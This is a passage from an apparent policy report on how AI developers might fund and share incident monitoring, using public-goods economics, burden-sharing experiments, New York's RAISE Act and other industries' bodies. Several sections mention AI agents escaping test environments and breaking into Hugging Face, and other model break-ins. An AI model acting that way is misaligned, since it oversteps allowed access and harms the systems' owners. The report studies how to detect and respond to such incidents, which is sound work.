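OpenAI and Anthropic are also contributing up to £200 million in model credits and access to the biosecurity work. That is more than the government's £165 million, although credits usually cost a developer less than their face value. This shows that developers will support a public safety programme on a large scale when they can contribute computing instead of cash. Credits would also be useful for shared monitoring, since much of the work consists of having models read transcripts, but the people who decide what an alert means would still have to be paid in cash.

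The United States also has a public body in this field, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Meserole notes that many developers have voluntary channels to the government, including to the centre. The testimony does not give the cost of these channels, and the government's side could be anything from a few officials receiving emails to a team of analysts.

### Beside the developers' revenue

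Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. If OpenAI still pays the Forum $500,000, the fee is about 0.001% of that revenue. The Forum's entire $3.0 million would be about 0.006%.

Despite its revenue, OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to The Next Web, so it has some reason to question every new bill. But the fee is just as small compared with that loss, which averaged nearly $120 million a day. One day's loss would run the Forum for about forty years at its 2025 level.

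The fee also leaves out most of what a developer spends on incidents. It does not cover the staff who answer alerts or prepare material for the exchange, or the computing for a search like Anthropic's of 481 million transcripts. The $400,000 of computing credit that OpenAI gave METR was nearly as much as OpenAI's apparent annual Forum fee. A developer's public accounts would not show whether it spends hundreds of times its fee on monitoring or hardly anything.

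That uncertainty matters less for the shared work. Even ten times the apparent fee would be 0.01% of OpenAI's revenue, so a lack of money cannot explain why the largest developers spend so little on the Forum.

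## Why might competing developers pay too little and report too little?

The largest developers can afford far more shared monitoring than they buy, but each receives only part of the benefit of what it pays for. Requiring every developer to pay a fee would raise money, but a shared system also needs incident reports, and a developer could pay the fee without submitting any.

OpenAI and Anthropic both belonged to the Frontier Model Forum in the summer of 2026, but Anthropic began checking its own tests only after OpenAI's public announcement. Anthropic had probably received no warning through the Forum, or none clear enough to act on. A bigger budget would have let the Forum hire more analysts, but they still would not have had OpenAI's alerts to study.

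### What the group should spend

Everyone uses the same unit of a non-rival good at once, so deciding how much to spend on it means adding up the benefits to all users. Someone buying bread, by contrast, compares the price of another loaf only with its value to them. In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson showed that spending on a non-rival good is at the right level when the last dollar brings its users one dollar of benefit in total. This condition depends only on non-rivalry, so it applies to confidential alerts as well as published warnings.

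In this invented example, three developers can pay into a common fund for analysis and warnings. If the fund spends G million dollars a year, each developer gains 2a√G million, where a stands for how much it has at stake. The square root makes each extra dollar less useful than the one before. The value of a is 5 for the largest developer, 3 for the middle one and 2 for the smallest. These numbers are not estimates of what real monitoring should cost.

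When the fund already holds $G million, one more dollar is worth a/√G dollars to a developer. It is worth (5 + 3 + 2)/√G dollars to the three developers combined, which equals one dollar when √G is 10. Together, they should therefore spend $100 million.

If each developer decides alone, the largest counts only its own gain of 5/√G per extra dollar and stops at $25 million. Another dollar would then bring the middle developer 60 cents and the smallest 40 cents, so neither contributes.

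| $ million a year | Largest | Middle | Smallest | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain when the fund spends 25 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Payment | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Net gain | 25 | 30 | 20 | 75 |

The fund receives $25 million a year, a quarter of the $100 million that would be best for the three developers together. With $100 million, they would gain $200 million between them, or $100 million after costs. Acting separately, they gain only $75 million after costs, so they lose $25 million a year.

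The largest developer pays for everything and ends up worse off than the middle one. Mancur Olson, another economist, argued in 1965 that this is typical of small groups, where smaller members tend to exploit larger ones. The member with the most at stake buys as much as it wants for itself, which is already more than the others would have bought. Here the middle developer would have bought $9 million worth on its own and the smallest $4 million.

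The largest developer would do better if it could convince the others that it would never pay. The middle one would then contribute $9 million, and the largest would gain $30 million without paying, compared with the $25 million it nets as the only payer. But the others have little reason to believe the threat, because with only $9 million in the fund, each extra dollar would bring the largest developer about $1.67 in benefits, so it would pay.

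In practice, nobody outside a developer knows how much it benefits from shared monitoring, and the developer may not want to reveal it. If the bill depends on how much each member says it benefits, members will say they benefit very little. *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017) quotes Samuelson's warning that "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals". Hammond, in *The Economist as Social Physician*, a history of Samuelson's theory, notes that Samuelson thought neither markets nor voluntary contributions could solve this problem, and that he proposed no method that would.

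### Adding the public

So far the example has counted only the developers. Suppose the public, including the owners of systems like the 15 that downloaded Claude's malicious package, has as much at stake as all three developers combined, so its *a* is 10. The total is then 20, and the right sum rises to $400 million.

Even if developers acted as one, they would spend only $100 million, because beyond that each extra dollar would bring them less than a dollar of benefit. At that point, another dollar would still bring developers and the public two dollars of benefit combined. Acting as one would therefore end developers' free riding on one another but leave the fund at a quarter of the right size.

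Liability can shift some of the public's stake onto the developers. If courts made them pay for half of the harm the public suffers, the industry would act as if its total a were 15 and would raise its spending to $225 million. But the same lawsuits would make it riskier for a developer to admit that an incident had happened, so liability can increase funding while reducing the number of reports.

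### What a report costs its sender

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $5 million in legal work and lost business, and would save it $1 million because others would help it find the cause. The report would also spare other developers and the public $40 million of harm. It is worth making overall, but the developer would lose $4 million by making it. The membership fee doesn't affect the decision, since the developer owes it whether or not it reports.

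*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) recommended that AI developers share more about incidents, including through joint channels. Its 59 contributors included people who worked at OpenAI and Google. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield et al., 2021) explained that developers hold back because reporting their own incidents damages their reputations, and that this damage is harder to accept if they cannot trust competitors to report theirs. A customer comparing two companies may prefer the one with no published incidents, even if that company doesn't report its incidents.

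A report also creates evidence. A lawyer for someone harmed by the Hugging Face breach would want to know that OpenAI's first alert had come two weeks earlier. And a report detailed enough to help another developer can give away trade secrets.

The body that receives a report can leak it. In January 2003, Next Generation Software Services broke off relations with CERT, claiming that CERT had passed details of software flaws to the company's potential competitors.

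*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes that dispute and another case from the same period, in which a hacker intercepted CERT's documents about a flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list. Companies also feared that a freedom of information request could expose what they told a government body, or that someone might sue them over information they had shared in good faith. Safe harbours, legal rules that shield a company from specified liability when it reports in good faith, address only the fear of being sued.

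Avin and colleagues suggest letting developers report incidents anonymously to a trusted third party until regulators require reports. This could work for common near misses, but it would work less well for a spectacular incident, because there are so few frontier developers that the others could probably guess who reported it.

Reporting also has some benefits for the company that does it. It can show customers that the company takes security seriously, and staying silent gains little if the incident is about to become public anyway. When OpenAI announced its role in July, Hugging Face already had the name of an OpenAI server. No outsider knew about the June alert, however. Developers have the least reason to report near misses, even though others could learn from them before anyone gets hurt.

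### Two models of sharing between companies

Economists modelled these incentives in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging industries to set up information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), through which companies in one sector exchange security warnings. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, considered two companies that each choose how much to spend on security. When one shares its information, part of its spending also protects the other. The model assumes that a breach costs a company a fixed amount, whatever happens to the other company, so neither can profit from the other's breach. Gordon and colleagues deliberately left out the motive to gain from a rival's misfortune so that they could look for subtler obstacles to sharing.

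In the simplest version, a dollar of a partner's shared spending protects a company as well as a dollar of its own. Suppose two companies would each spend $10 million alone, and each shares half of its security information. Each then spends about $6.7 million and gets another $3.3 million worth of protection from its partner, so both are as safe as before while spending a third less.

Under other assumptions, sharing can make a company safer or less safe. In one of the paper's numerical cases, a company cuts its own security spending so much that its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. But if somebody enforces the sharing at no cost, the sum of each company's security spending and expected losses from breaches always falls.

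Sharing can break down when companies choose how much to share. If the first company in the example stops sharing, the second has to go back to spending $10 million. Half of that still protects the first company, which can now cut its own spending to $5 million. The second company gets nothing in return, so it has no reason to keep sharing. Gordon and colleagues conclude that, without a further incentive, neither company will share anything.

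Sharing collapses in the model even though disclosure carries no risk of embarrassment, lawsuits or leaks. Firms in the model withhold information to make their competitors spend more on security, which is an unlikely reason for an AI developer to keep quiet about an escaped agent. Fear of embarrassment, lawsuits or leaks is a likelier reason, and it would make the problem in the model worse.

Gordon and colleagues also cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC. ISACs were only a few years old then, and many of those companies may not have belonged to one, so the survey is weak evidence of how members behave.

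One proposed remedy is to charge each member for the losses other members actually suffer, minus a fixed sum equal to the losses those members would expect if everybody spent and shared the ideal amount. Each company would then care about other members' breaches as much as its own. If everyone behaved ideally, the net charges would average zero. However, the body running the scheme would need to verify every loss and know how each company's spending affected its risk. For AI, that would mean charging Google more because Anthropic had an accident, and proving that Google could have helped to prevent it.

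A simpler option, which they mention but do not analyse, is a fee that varies with how much a member shares. A discount might encourage a developer to send in routine findings that would do it little harm. But if the Forum charges about $500,000 a year, even a full refund would not change the decision of the developer in the earlier example, which stood to lose $4 million by reporting. A discount might also lead members to send in dozens of trivial reports while holding back the serious one.

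Gal-Or and Ghose added competition for customers, which Gordon and colleagues had left out. In their model, two companies selling similar products first choose how much to spend on security and how much security information to share, then set prices. Sharing can hurt the company that does it, because news of its breaches may leak and drive customers away. It also helps the competitor, whose customers feel safer knowing the two companies cooperate.

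A company can gain from sharing even when it increases demand for a competitor's product, because the competitor can then raise its prices, which allows the company that shared to raise its own. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore find some sharing even between companies that act purely for profit. They find more among larger companies, and more when the products are close substitutes, because a price war would then do more damage. If sharing reduced the competitor's demand, neither company would share anything.

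This encouraging result may not apply to frontier developers, even though they are large and sell fairly similar products. The model assumes that a company's first small step towards sharing costs less than it brings in. For AI incidents, the first step may be the most expensive, since a single report of an escaped agent can make headlines. Sharing also can't reassure customers unless they know about it, and the Forum does not publish even a count of its alerts.

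The incentive to share information also weakens when security costs grow with sales. Shared information then lowers a competitor's cost per sale, so it can cut its prices. The cost of monitoring AI models probably grows this way, because more use produces more transcripts to check.

Even in the hopeful version, companies acting separately share less than would be best for society. An alliance that maximised its members' joint profits would share more, but still too little, because it would ignore part of the benefit to customers. Similarly, in the funding example, a united industry spends $100 million when the right sum is $400 million. Gal-Or and Ghose still prefer such alliances to no coordination, provided that members do not use them to fix prices.

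### Few developers, meeting often

These models may be too pessimistic for an industry with so few companies. In the funding example, the largest developer pays $25 million because it receives half of the industry's benefit. If ten equal developers shared the same total benefit, each would have an a of 1, and uncoordinated spending would be only $1 million. Three equal developers would spend about $11 million. A small group with one dominant member therefore spends the most, even if that member has reason to object to how much it pays.

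Something like this happened when OpenAI alone supplied the computing credit for METR's investigation. But OpenAI's own agents had broken in, so it had other reasons to pay.

By contrast, the Forum's members seem to pay equal fees. They can sustain this partly because the Forum can exclude non-payers from its confidential exchange.

Developers also deal with one another year after year, which makes cheating less attractive. Suppose the three agree to spend the full $100 million, of which the smallest pays $15 million a year. If it stops paying, the fund falls to $85 million and its gain drops from $40 million to about $37 million, so it is roughly $12 million better off that year. If the others then abandon the agreement, spending returns to $25 million, and the smallest developer nets $20 million a year instead of $25 million. Within three more years it has lost more than it gained by not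 paying.

This works only if developers care about what happens three years from now. A developer that expected to pull far ahead of its competitors or go out of business before then might take the $12 million. The Forum's requirement that members promise at least three years of support is a sensible precaution against that.

Repeated dealings among members do less to encourage reporting than payment. Everyone can see when a member hasn't paid, but a missing report is hard to notice, so the others don't know when to retaliate. The public could not tell that Google was keeping quiet about Gemini's break-ins until a newspaper reported them. Outsiders can't tell a developer with no incidents from one that hides them unless someone has the right to inspect their records.

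In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, sharing by one company can lead its competitor to share more, which is another reason for hope. A company that commits first shares more than it would if both chose at the same time, and both companies earn higher profits. The events of summer 2026 fit this only partly, since Anthropic followed OpenAI's example within days but Google did not.

### Copying by Chinese competitors

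American developers exchange alerts about distillation because they stand to lose from it, and they have also been open about the problem publicly. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used distillation to copy its model's abilities. OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was trying to free-ride on the work of American developers. Google published a blog post about a rise in attempts to copy its models, but it was much less open about its own model's break-ins.

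Developers also have an unusual reason to help one another prevent copying. A cheap imitation of OpenAI's model would also compete with Google's and Anthropic's models, so Google protects its own sales when it helps OpenAI stop the copying. But an ordinary accident at OpenAI might send customers to Google. Gordon and colleagues recognise that a company that profits from a competitor's breach has a further reason not to share information, although their model leaves this out.

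So the distillation alerts are consistent with the pessimistic view, which predicts that developers will share when they expect to benefit themselves. Even this exchange has stayed limited. People familiar with it told the news organisation that the companies were unsure how much competition law allowed them to share and wanted clearer guidance from the US government. In 2025, the government had called for an AI information sharing and analysis center, partly to deal with copying. A developer deciding whether to report an escaped agent would face the same legal uncertainty.

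## How can the bill be divided among developers of unequal size?

The three developers in the funding example would together be $25 million a year better off if they jointly spent $100 million on monitoring than if the largest bought $25 million worth alone. To get that gain, they have to agree on how to divide the bill. Any rule for dividing it needs numbers that the fund can check. Unless the law compels payment, the rule also has to leave each developer better off than if that developer refused to pay.

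In this table, B is the fund's budget.

| Rule | One developer's charge | What the fund has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | B ÷ number of developers | Who the members are |
| Size tiers | A set fee for each size band | Each developer's band |
| Revenue share | B × its revenue ÷ total revenue | Sales |
| Compute or usage share | B × its training compute or usage ÷ the total | Computing records |
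| Risk charge | B × its risk score ÷ the sum of all scores | How likely and how harmful its incidents are |
| Benefit share | B × its gain from the last dollar ÷ everyone's gain from it | What monitoring is worth to each developer |
| Shapley value | Its gain from the fund − its average marginal contribution | What the fund would be worth to every possible group |

### Charging by size

A flat fee requires no disclosure and is hard to manipulate, although two affiliated companies might try to share one membership. But a fee large enough to fund serious analysis would be trivial for Google and could keep a start-up from joining.

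Under equal shares, developers also disagree about how large the budget should be. In the example, each developer pays a third of every dollar, so each wants the fund to grow until another dollar brings that developer only 33 cents of benefit. The largest would want a budget of $225 million, the middle one $81 million and the smallest $36 million.

Size tiers are easier on small developers. New York's financial regulator already bills cryptocurrency firms this way. It sorts them into small, medium and large by the assets they hold and the transactions they carry out, then adds a baseline charge, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*. But every boundary between tiers gives developers near it a reason to stay just below it. If the fee were $1 million below $10 billion of revenue and $5 million above it, a developer close to the boundary could save $4 million by delaying one sale until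 January.

A fee set as a share of revenue has no such jumps, and auditors already check the revenue of listed companies. The rate would be so low that no developer would turn away customers to avoid the fee. Developers would instead try to lower it through what they count as revenue. When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud provider, the developer might record the whole price or only the part it keeps. A company that sells AI as part of an office software subscription could attribute most of the price to the software.

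Revenue is also a poor guide to danger. The unreleased research model that helped break into Hugging Face had no sales at all.

A charge based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, would cover a powerful model before its release. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, already uses this measure. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A fund could reuse developers' compute figures, but these come from their own records, and a developer could lower its charge by training a smaller model and running it longer on each question.

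Charging by usage, measured for example by the amount of text a developer's models process, would more closely match the cost of checking transcripts. But a developer would pay heavily for millions of harmless requests and almost nothing for a dangerous internal experiment.

### Charging by risk or incident record

An insurer charges more for a house with bad wiring, which gives the owner a reason to fix it. A risk charge would give a developer the same reason to fix poorly isolated test environments, if someone could score the risk accurately. Accurate scoring would be expensive, as METR's investigation of a single incident showed. Developers would also learn what the assessors looked for and improve that first.

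Charging developers according to their number of past incidents could discourage reporting, even though incidents are easy to count, because most of what a fund knows about them comes from the developers' own reports. Suppose a developer discovers a near miss. Writing it up would cost $20,000, and the advice it would get from others is worth $30,000, so it gains $10,000 by filing a report. If the fund charged $50,000 per report, the developer would instead lose $40,000 by filing, so it would not report the near miss.

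A charge per report would therefore discourage developers from looking for incidents and disclosing them. Anthropic searched its own test runs in July and published the three incidents it found. It would have paid for all three, while a developer that never searched would have paid nothing. Developers would also have a reason to combine five related breaches into one report.

It would be better to add a surcharge when outsiders uncover an incident that the developer knew about but did not report. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, allowing the attorney general to seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first failure to report a covered incident and up to $3 million for each later failure. These sums look too small for serious cases. The developer in the earlier example, which stood to lose $4 million by reporting, would do better to stay silent even if it were certain to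 be caught.

### Charging by benefit

In 1919 the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed charging people for a public good in proportion to what each gains from the last unit of it. In the example, the largest developer would pay 50 cents of every dollar, the middle one 30 cents and the smallest 20 cents. Each would want the fund to grow until another dollar benefited it only as much as its share of that dollar. All three reach this point at $100 million, so they agree on the budget. They pay $50 million, $30 million and $20 million. Each receives benefits worth twice its payment, so its net gain equals what it pays.

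But developers would have a reason to understate their stakes, which is the problem Samuelson warned about. If the smallest developer reported half its true stake, the fund would set a budget of $81 million and charge that developer $9 million. Its true gain would be $36 million, so it would net $27 million instead of $20 million, while the other two would be worse off.

Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, took a different approach in 1953. Applied here, his method treats the developers as joining the fund one at a time and credits each with what its arrival adds. Because that amount depends on the order of arrival, Shapley averaged it over every possible order.

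If the fund can shut out non-members, the largest developer would net $25 million on its own, the middle one $9 million and the smallest $4 million. The largest and middle together would net $64 million, the largest and smallest $49 million, and the middle and smallest $25 million. All three together would net $100 million.

| Order of joining | What the smallest adds ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Smallest first (two orders) | 4 |
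| Largest, then smallest | 24 |
| Middle, then smallest | 16 |
| Smallest last (two orders) | 36 |

On average over the six orders, the smallest developer adds $20 million, the middle one $30 million and the largest $50 million. The Shapley value therefore produces the same net gains as Lindahl's rule, and so the same charges. The results match because the benefit formula in this example uses a square root. With other formulas, the two rules usually give different charges.

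Shapley's method can also account for contributions other than money. A small developer with unusually informative incident records would add a lot to any group it joined, so it would pay less. However, with six developers, somebody would have to estimate what the fund was worth to each of the 63 groups they could form. The method therefore seems more useful for checking whether a simple formula is roughly fair than for calculating the bills.

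Neither rule depends on who causes the danger. In the version of the example that includes the public, taxpayers would pay half of the $400 million budget under benefit shares. Someone who thinks developers should pay for the risks they create would reject that division, even though it matches the benefits exactly.

### What each developer would accept

Even the best division is of little use if a developer rejects it. This table compares several ways to fund the $100 million budget with the outcome if the developers reach no agreement.

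| $ million a year (largest, middle, smallest) | Charges | Net gains |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement, warnings free to all | 25, 0, 0 | 25, 30, 20 |
| Equal shares | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 66.7, 26.7, 6.7 |
| Benefit shares or Shapley value | 50, 30, 20 | 50, 30, 20 |
| A fifth off for the smaller two | 60, 24, 16 | 40, 36, 24 |
| Equal net gains | 66.7, 26.7, 6.7 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 |

If the fund can exclude non-payers, a developer that refuses to pay must manage alone, for a net gain of $25 million, $9 million or $4 million, depending on its size. All three developers would then accept even an equal split of the bill, since the smallest would still net $6.7 million by joining, compared with $4 million alone. The Frontier Model Forum appears to charge a flat fee, which is consistent with this result.

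An equal split can fail, though. If the smallest developer had half as much at stake, the best budget would be $81 million, and its third of the bill would be $27 million. The fund would be worth only $18 million to it, so it would refuse.

If the fund publishes its warnings, the two smaller developers can free ride and gain $30 million and $20 million. Both would therefore reject equal shares. Benefit shares would leave them with the same gains as free riding, so they would have no reason to sign.

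If the two smaller developers each get a fifth off their benefit shares and the largest makes up the difference, all three do better than with no agreement. All three would accept an agreement only if the largest paid between $50 million and $75 million. If the largest paid less, at least one of the others would do better by free riding, and if it paid more, it would rather act alone.

*The impact of burden sharing rules* (Kesternich, Lange and Sturm, 2014) reports an experiment that tested several burden-sharing rules on groups of four people. Two members of each group earned 0.7 tokens for every token anyone paid into a common fund, and the other two earned 0.3. Everyone proposed a minimum, and the lowest proposal became binding. Every rule raised earnings compared with purely voluntary payments.

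The most successful rule aimed to give everyone equal earnings. Each of the bigger beneficiaries had to pay 45% of the agreed sum and each of the smaller ones 5%. If payments had been proportional to benefits, the shares would have been 35% and 15%. Even the bigger beneficiaries earned more under this rule than under any other, because the group contributed more. This suggests the largest AI developer might gain by accepting more than its proportional share. However, the experimenters set the benefits themselves, whereas a real fund would have to estimate them.

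### Pledges that depend on one another

A developer may also hope that the others will go ahead without it. If the smallest refused to pay $16 million, the other two would do best to spend $64 million together. The smallest would then get $32 million of benefit for free, more than the $24 million it would net by signing. Likewise, if the middle developer stayed out and the other two went ahead, they would spend $49 million, and it would get $42 million of benefit for free instead of netting $36 million.

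The largest developer could pay enough to keep both of them in the agreement, but this would cost it at least $74 million. That would leave it with at most $26 million, barely more than the $25 million it nets with no agreement.

An all-or-nothing pledge, in which each developer promises to pay only if the others do, is a cheaper way to remove the temptation to free-ride. The smallest developer then nets $24 million with an agreement and $20 million without one, so it signs.

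The condition is hard to make believable. If the smallest developer refused anyway, the other two could still gain $9 million between them by going ahead, and the smallest knows this. The developers could address this by giving their money to a trustee with binding instructions to return it unless all three have paid.

Economists have run many experiments on pledges of this kind. Cadsby and Maynes (1999), in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, gave each member of a ten-person group 10 tokens per round. Everyone earned a reward if the group's contributions reached a target. When the group fell short, people lost their contributions in some sessions and got them back in others.

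With a target of 75 tokens and no refund, average contributions over the last five rounds were about 2, 31 and 4 tokens in the three sessions. With a refund, they were between 66 and 76 tokens in all four sessions. When the target was only 25 tokens, the refund made no clear difference because people had less to lose.

But the groups with refunds often just missed the target. In two sessions with the 75-token target and a small reward, contributions averaged 67 and 72 tokens, but the groups reached the target in only three and two of 25 rounds, respectively. A refund removes the fear of wasting money, but people still try to pay slightly less than their share. A monitoring fund should therefore fix each developer's share before asking for pledges.

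Refunds can be more effective when contributors also receive a bonus if the project fails. In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) gave groups of ten people two minutes to raise money for projects that were always worth more to the group than they cost. Groups funded 43.5% of projects with a refund alone, and 60.5% when failed projects also paid a bonus of 20% of each pledge. When only pledges from the first minute earned the bonus, groups funded 67.0%. The difference between the two bonus schemes could easily be due to chance, but the early bonus cost less.

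A government or foundation could offer developers a similar bonus. In the three-developer example, a 20% bonus on pledges of $60 million, $24 million and $16 million would still leave each developer better off if the agreement succeeded than if it failed, so no developer would pledge hoping it would fail.

*The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (List and Lucking-Reiley, 2002) adds evidence from a field experiment, which varied the letters that 3,000 households received from a university fundraising campaign. Promising a refund increased donations, as did announcing that part of the goal had already been raised. Increasing that part from 10% to 67% of the goal raised contributions nearly sixfold. One large early commitment to a monitoring fund might likewise attract others, although companies considering multi-year contracts may not behave like households deciding whether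 to donate.

The number of developers could be a bigger obstacle. In *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, Detemple and Kosfeld let people volunteer for a binding agreement to contribute, which took effect only if every volunteer then voted for it. Those who stayed out benefited without paying. Such agreements almost never formed when groups had eight or twelve people instead of four. Most people were willing to go ahead when nearly everyone had volunteered, but a few objected strongly, and a single objection could block the agreement.

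The Frontier Model Forum has six members, which is between the group sizes that Detemple and Kosfeld tested. A pledge that took effect once developers had promised, say, 80% of the budget would be harder for one member to block. But it would also let a small developer hope that the others could reach 80% without its contribution.

### Compulsory levies

Under a levy, the state requires every developer above a certain size to pay by formula, so the smallest developer in the example can no longer stay out and receive $32 million of benefit for free. Equal shares then become possible even when warnings are public, although a developer that would be worse off under them will probably lobby against the law.

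New York is about to impose a charge of this kind, though only to pay for its own regulator. The RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to cover the state's costs of administering the law "in pro rata shares", but doesn't define what the shares should be proportional to. Revenue, training compute and a simple headcount would all fit the wording.

The final amendments, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, give the state's financial regulator broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In September, WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that the new office had made its first full-time hire. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a compliance guide from late November, tells large developers to register by 1 January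 and to track their assessments, but gives no formula for calculating them.

The missing formula could matter a great deal, because some possible formulas differ by a factor of more than ten for the same company.

### Dividing $50 million

Suppose the Forum's six members had to fund a $50 million annual budget. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion at an annual rate. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. For the other four, the calculation uses approximate company-wide revenue in 2025: $720 billion for Amazon, $400 billion for Alphabet (Google's parent company), $300 billion for Microsoft and $200 billion for Meta. Their revenue has probably grown since, so their true shares would be slightly higher.

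In the last column, no company pays more than 25% of the budget, and the others make up the difference in proportion to their revenue.

| $ million a year | Flat fee | Revenue share | Revenue share, capped at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.3 | 20.7 | 12.5 |
| Alphabet | 8.3 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| Microsoft | 8.3 | 8.6 | 12.1 |
| Meta | 8.3 | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Anthropic | 8.3 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 8.3 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

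If the bill were divided in proportion to total revenue, Amazon would pay 41%, mostly because of sales unrelated to frontier AI. OpenAI and Anthropic together would pay less than 7%, although most of the breaches described so far involved their models.

The cap lowers Amazon's bill, but Microsoft and Meta pay most of the difference. A tighter cap of 20% would change the result sharply, with the four conglomerates paying $10 million each, Anthropic $5.8 million and OpenAI $4.2 million.

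Fees based only on AI revenue would be hard to calculate for a conglomerate, although they sound fairer, because it would have to separate its AI revenue from the rest. Google, for example, uses its Gemini models in its search engine, where no customer pays separately for them. A conglomerate could also reduce its fee by putting its AI laboratory into a subsidiary with hardly any sales.

The RAISE Act includes the revenue of all affiliated companies in its test for whether a developer is large. This is a sensible way to determine who pays, but a less sensible way to set how much each developer pays unless the formula also has a cap.

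Dividing the bill by revenue also counts some money twice. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and its suppliers include Amazon and Google. When a customer pays Anthropic and Anthropic pays Amazon for computing, the same dollar raises both companies' charges.

Charging by profit would cause worse problems. Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026 and had an operating loss of $567 million in the next, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Its net loss for the first nine months was about $104 billion, mostly because of changes in the accounting value of its convertible notes and derivatives. Under a charge based on operating profit, Anthropic would have paid for one quarter and owed nothing for the next, while the need for monitoring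 stayed the same. A developer that is losing money can still afford a small share of its revenue.

Revenue figures can also be out of date. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) puts Anthropic's full-year 2025 revenue at $4.59 billion. If the formula used that figure and left the other companies' unchanged, Anthropic's charge would fall from $2.0 million to about $137,000. New York's crypto billing handles this sort of problem by having firms pay quarterly estimates and settle the difference at the end of the year.

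A flat fee works for these six companies. Each could easily afford $8.3 million, which is about 0.017% of OpenAI's annualized revenue, and the fund would avoid disputes over what counts as AI. The flat fee stops working when smaller developers join. A seventh member with $500 million in revenue would owe $7.1 million, or 1.4% of its revenue, compared with about $14,000 under a plain revenue share. A modest fixed fee plus a capped revenue share would fall between these extremes, and developers could still calculate it from published accounts.

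### Thresholds and open-weight developers

Any compulsory charge needs a threshold, because collecting a few dollars from a tiny company would cost more than it raised. Under the RAISE Act, a developer pays only if it trains a frontier model and its group's revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report serious incidents but doesn't share the cost. This also works well for monitoring, because a small developer's warning may be as valuable as a large one's.

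However, if developers owed several million dollars as soon as their revenue passed $500 million, some would try to stay just below that threshold. Charging only for revenue above the threshold could avoid this. At the rate in the $50 million example, a developer with $510 million in revenue would then pay about $300.

The fixed compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations will gradually miss models it was meant to cover, because improved training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing.

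Open-weight developers are harder to charge fairly. Other companies can host an open-weight model and earn revenue from it, and the developer may never learn how many people use it. The developer would therefore pay very little if the bill were divided by revenue or usage. If the bill were divided by compute, the developer would pay as much as one that sells access to a similar model, even if it gave its own model away.

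The organisations that run an open-weight model hold the logs, so a fund could charge large hosting companies for usage and ask them for incident reports. This would miss people who run the model on their own machines, and it would raise costs for Hugging Face, the victim of July's incident.

Meta could pay a share based on its group revenue whether or not its models are open. A small non-profit developer has no such income, and many developers of open-weight models are in China, where an American levy might be impossible to collect. Taxpayers or the developers that do pay the levy would have to fund the analysis of incidents involving those models.

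## What do shared monitoring bodies in other industries show?

New York's regulator can draw on existing formulas for setting fees. American nuclear operators pay per reactor for shared oversight, banks pay according to their size for shared warnings, and listed companies pay according to their market value for inspections of auditors. Other schemes are free to users and funded by taxpayers, which has caused problems more than once.

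| Body | Who pays | Basis of the charge | Scale | Who governs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | 22 US nuclear operators | Sites and reactors | About $110 million a year | Mainly members' chief executives |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) | US aviation regulator | None | 91,970 reports in 2016 | NASA runs it |
| Financial sector's ISAC (FS-ISAC) | More than 5,000 members | Nine tiers by size | $50.9 million in 2024 | Board elected by the top five tiers |
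| State and local governments' ISAC (MS-ISAC) | Federal government until 2025, now mainly members | Budget or population | 5,618 members in June 2026 | Executive committee and members |
| CVE catalogue of software flaws | US federal government | None | About 40,000 new entries in 2024 | A board and a non-profit contractor |
| FINRA, which polices brokers | Brokerage firms | Revenue, staff and trades | More than $1 billion a year | More public than industry governors |
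| PCAOB, which inspects auditors | Mostly listed companies | Mostly market value | About $400 million in 2025 | Board appointed by the securities regulator |
| EU supervision of large platforms | The platforms | Users, with a cap based on profit | About €45 million in the first year | European Commission |

### Nuclear operators and their private inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran other US reactors saw that one operator's mistake could hurt all of them, and before the end of the year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect one another's plants. Every organisation licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States has been a member since. INPO gives this account in its own chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*,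 which the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published in May 2026.

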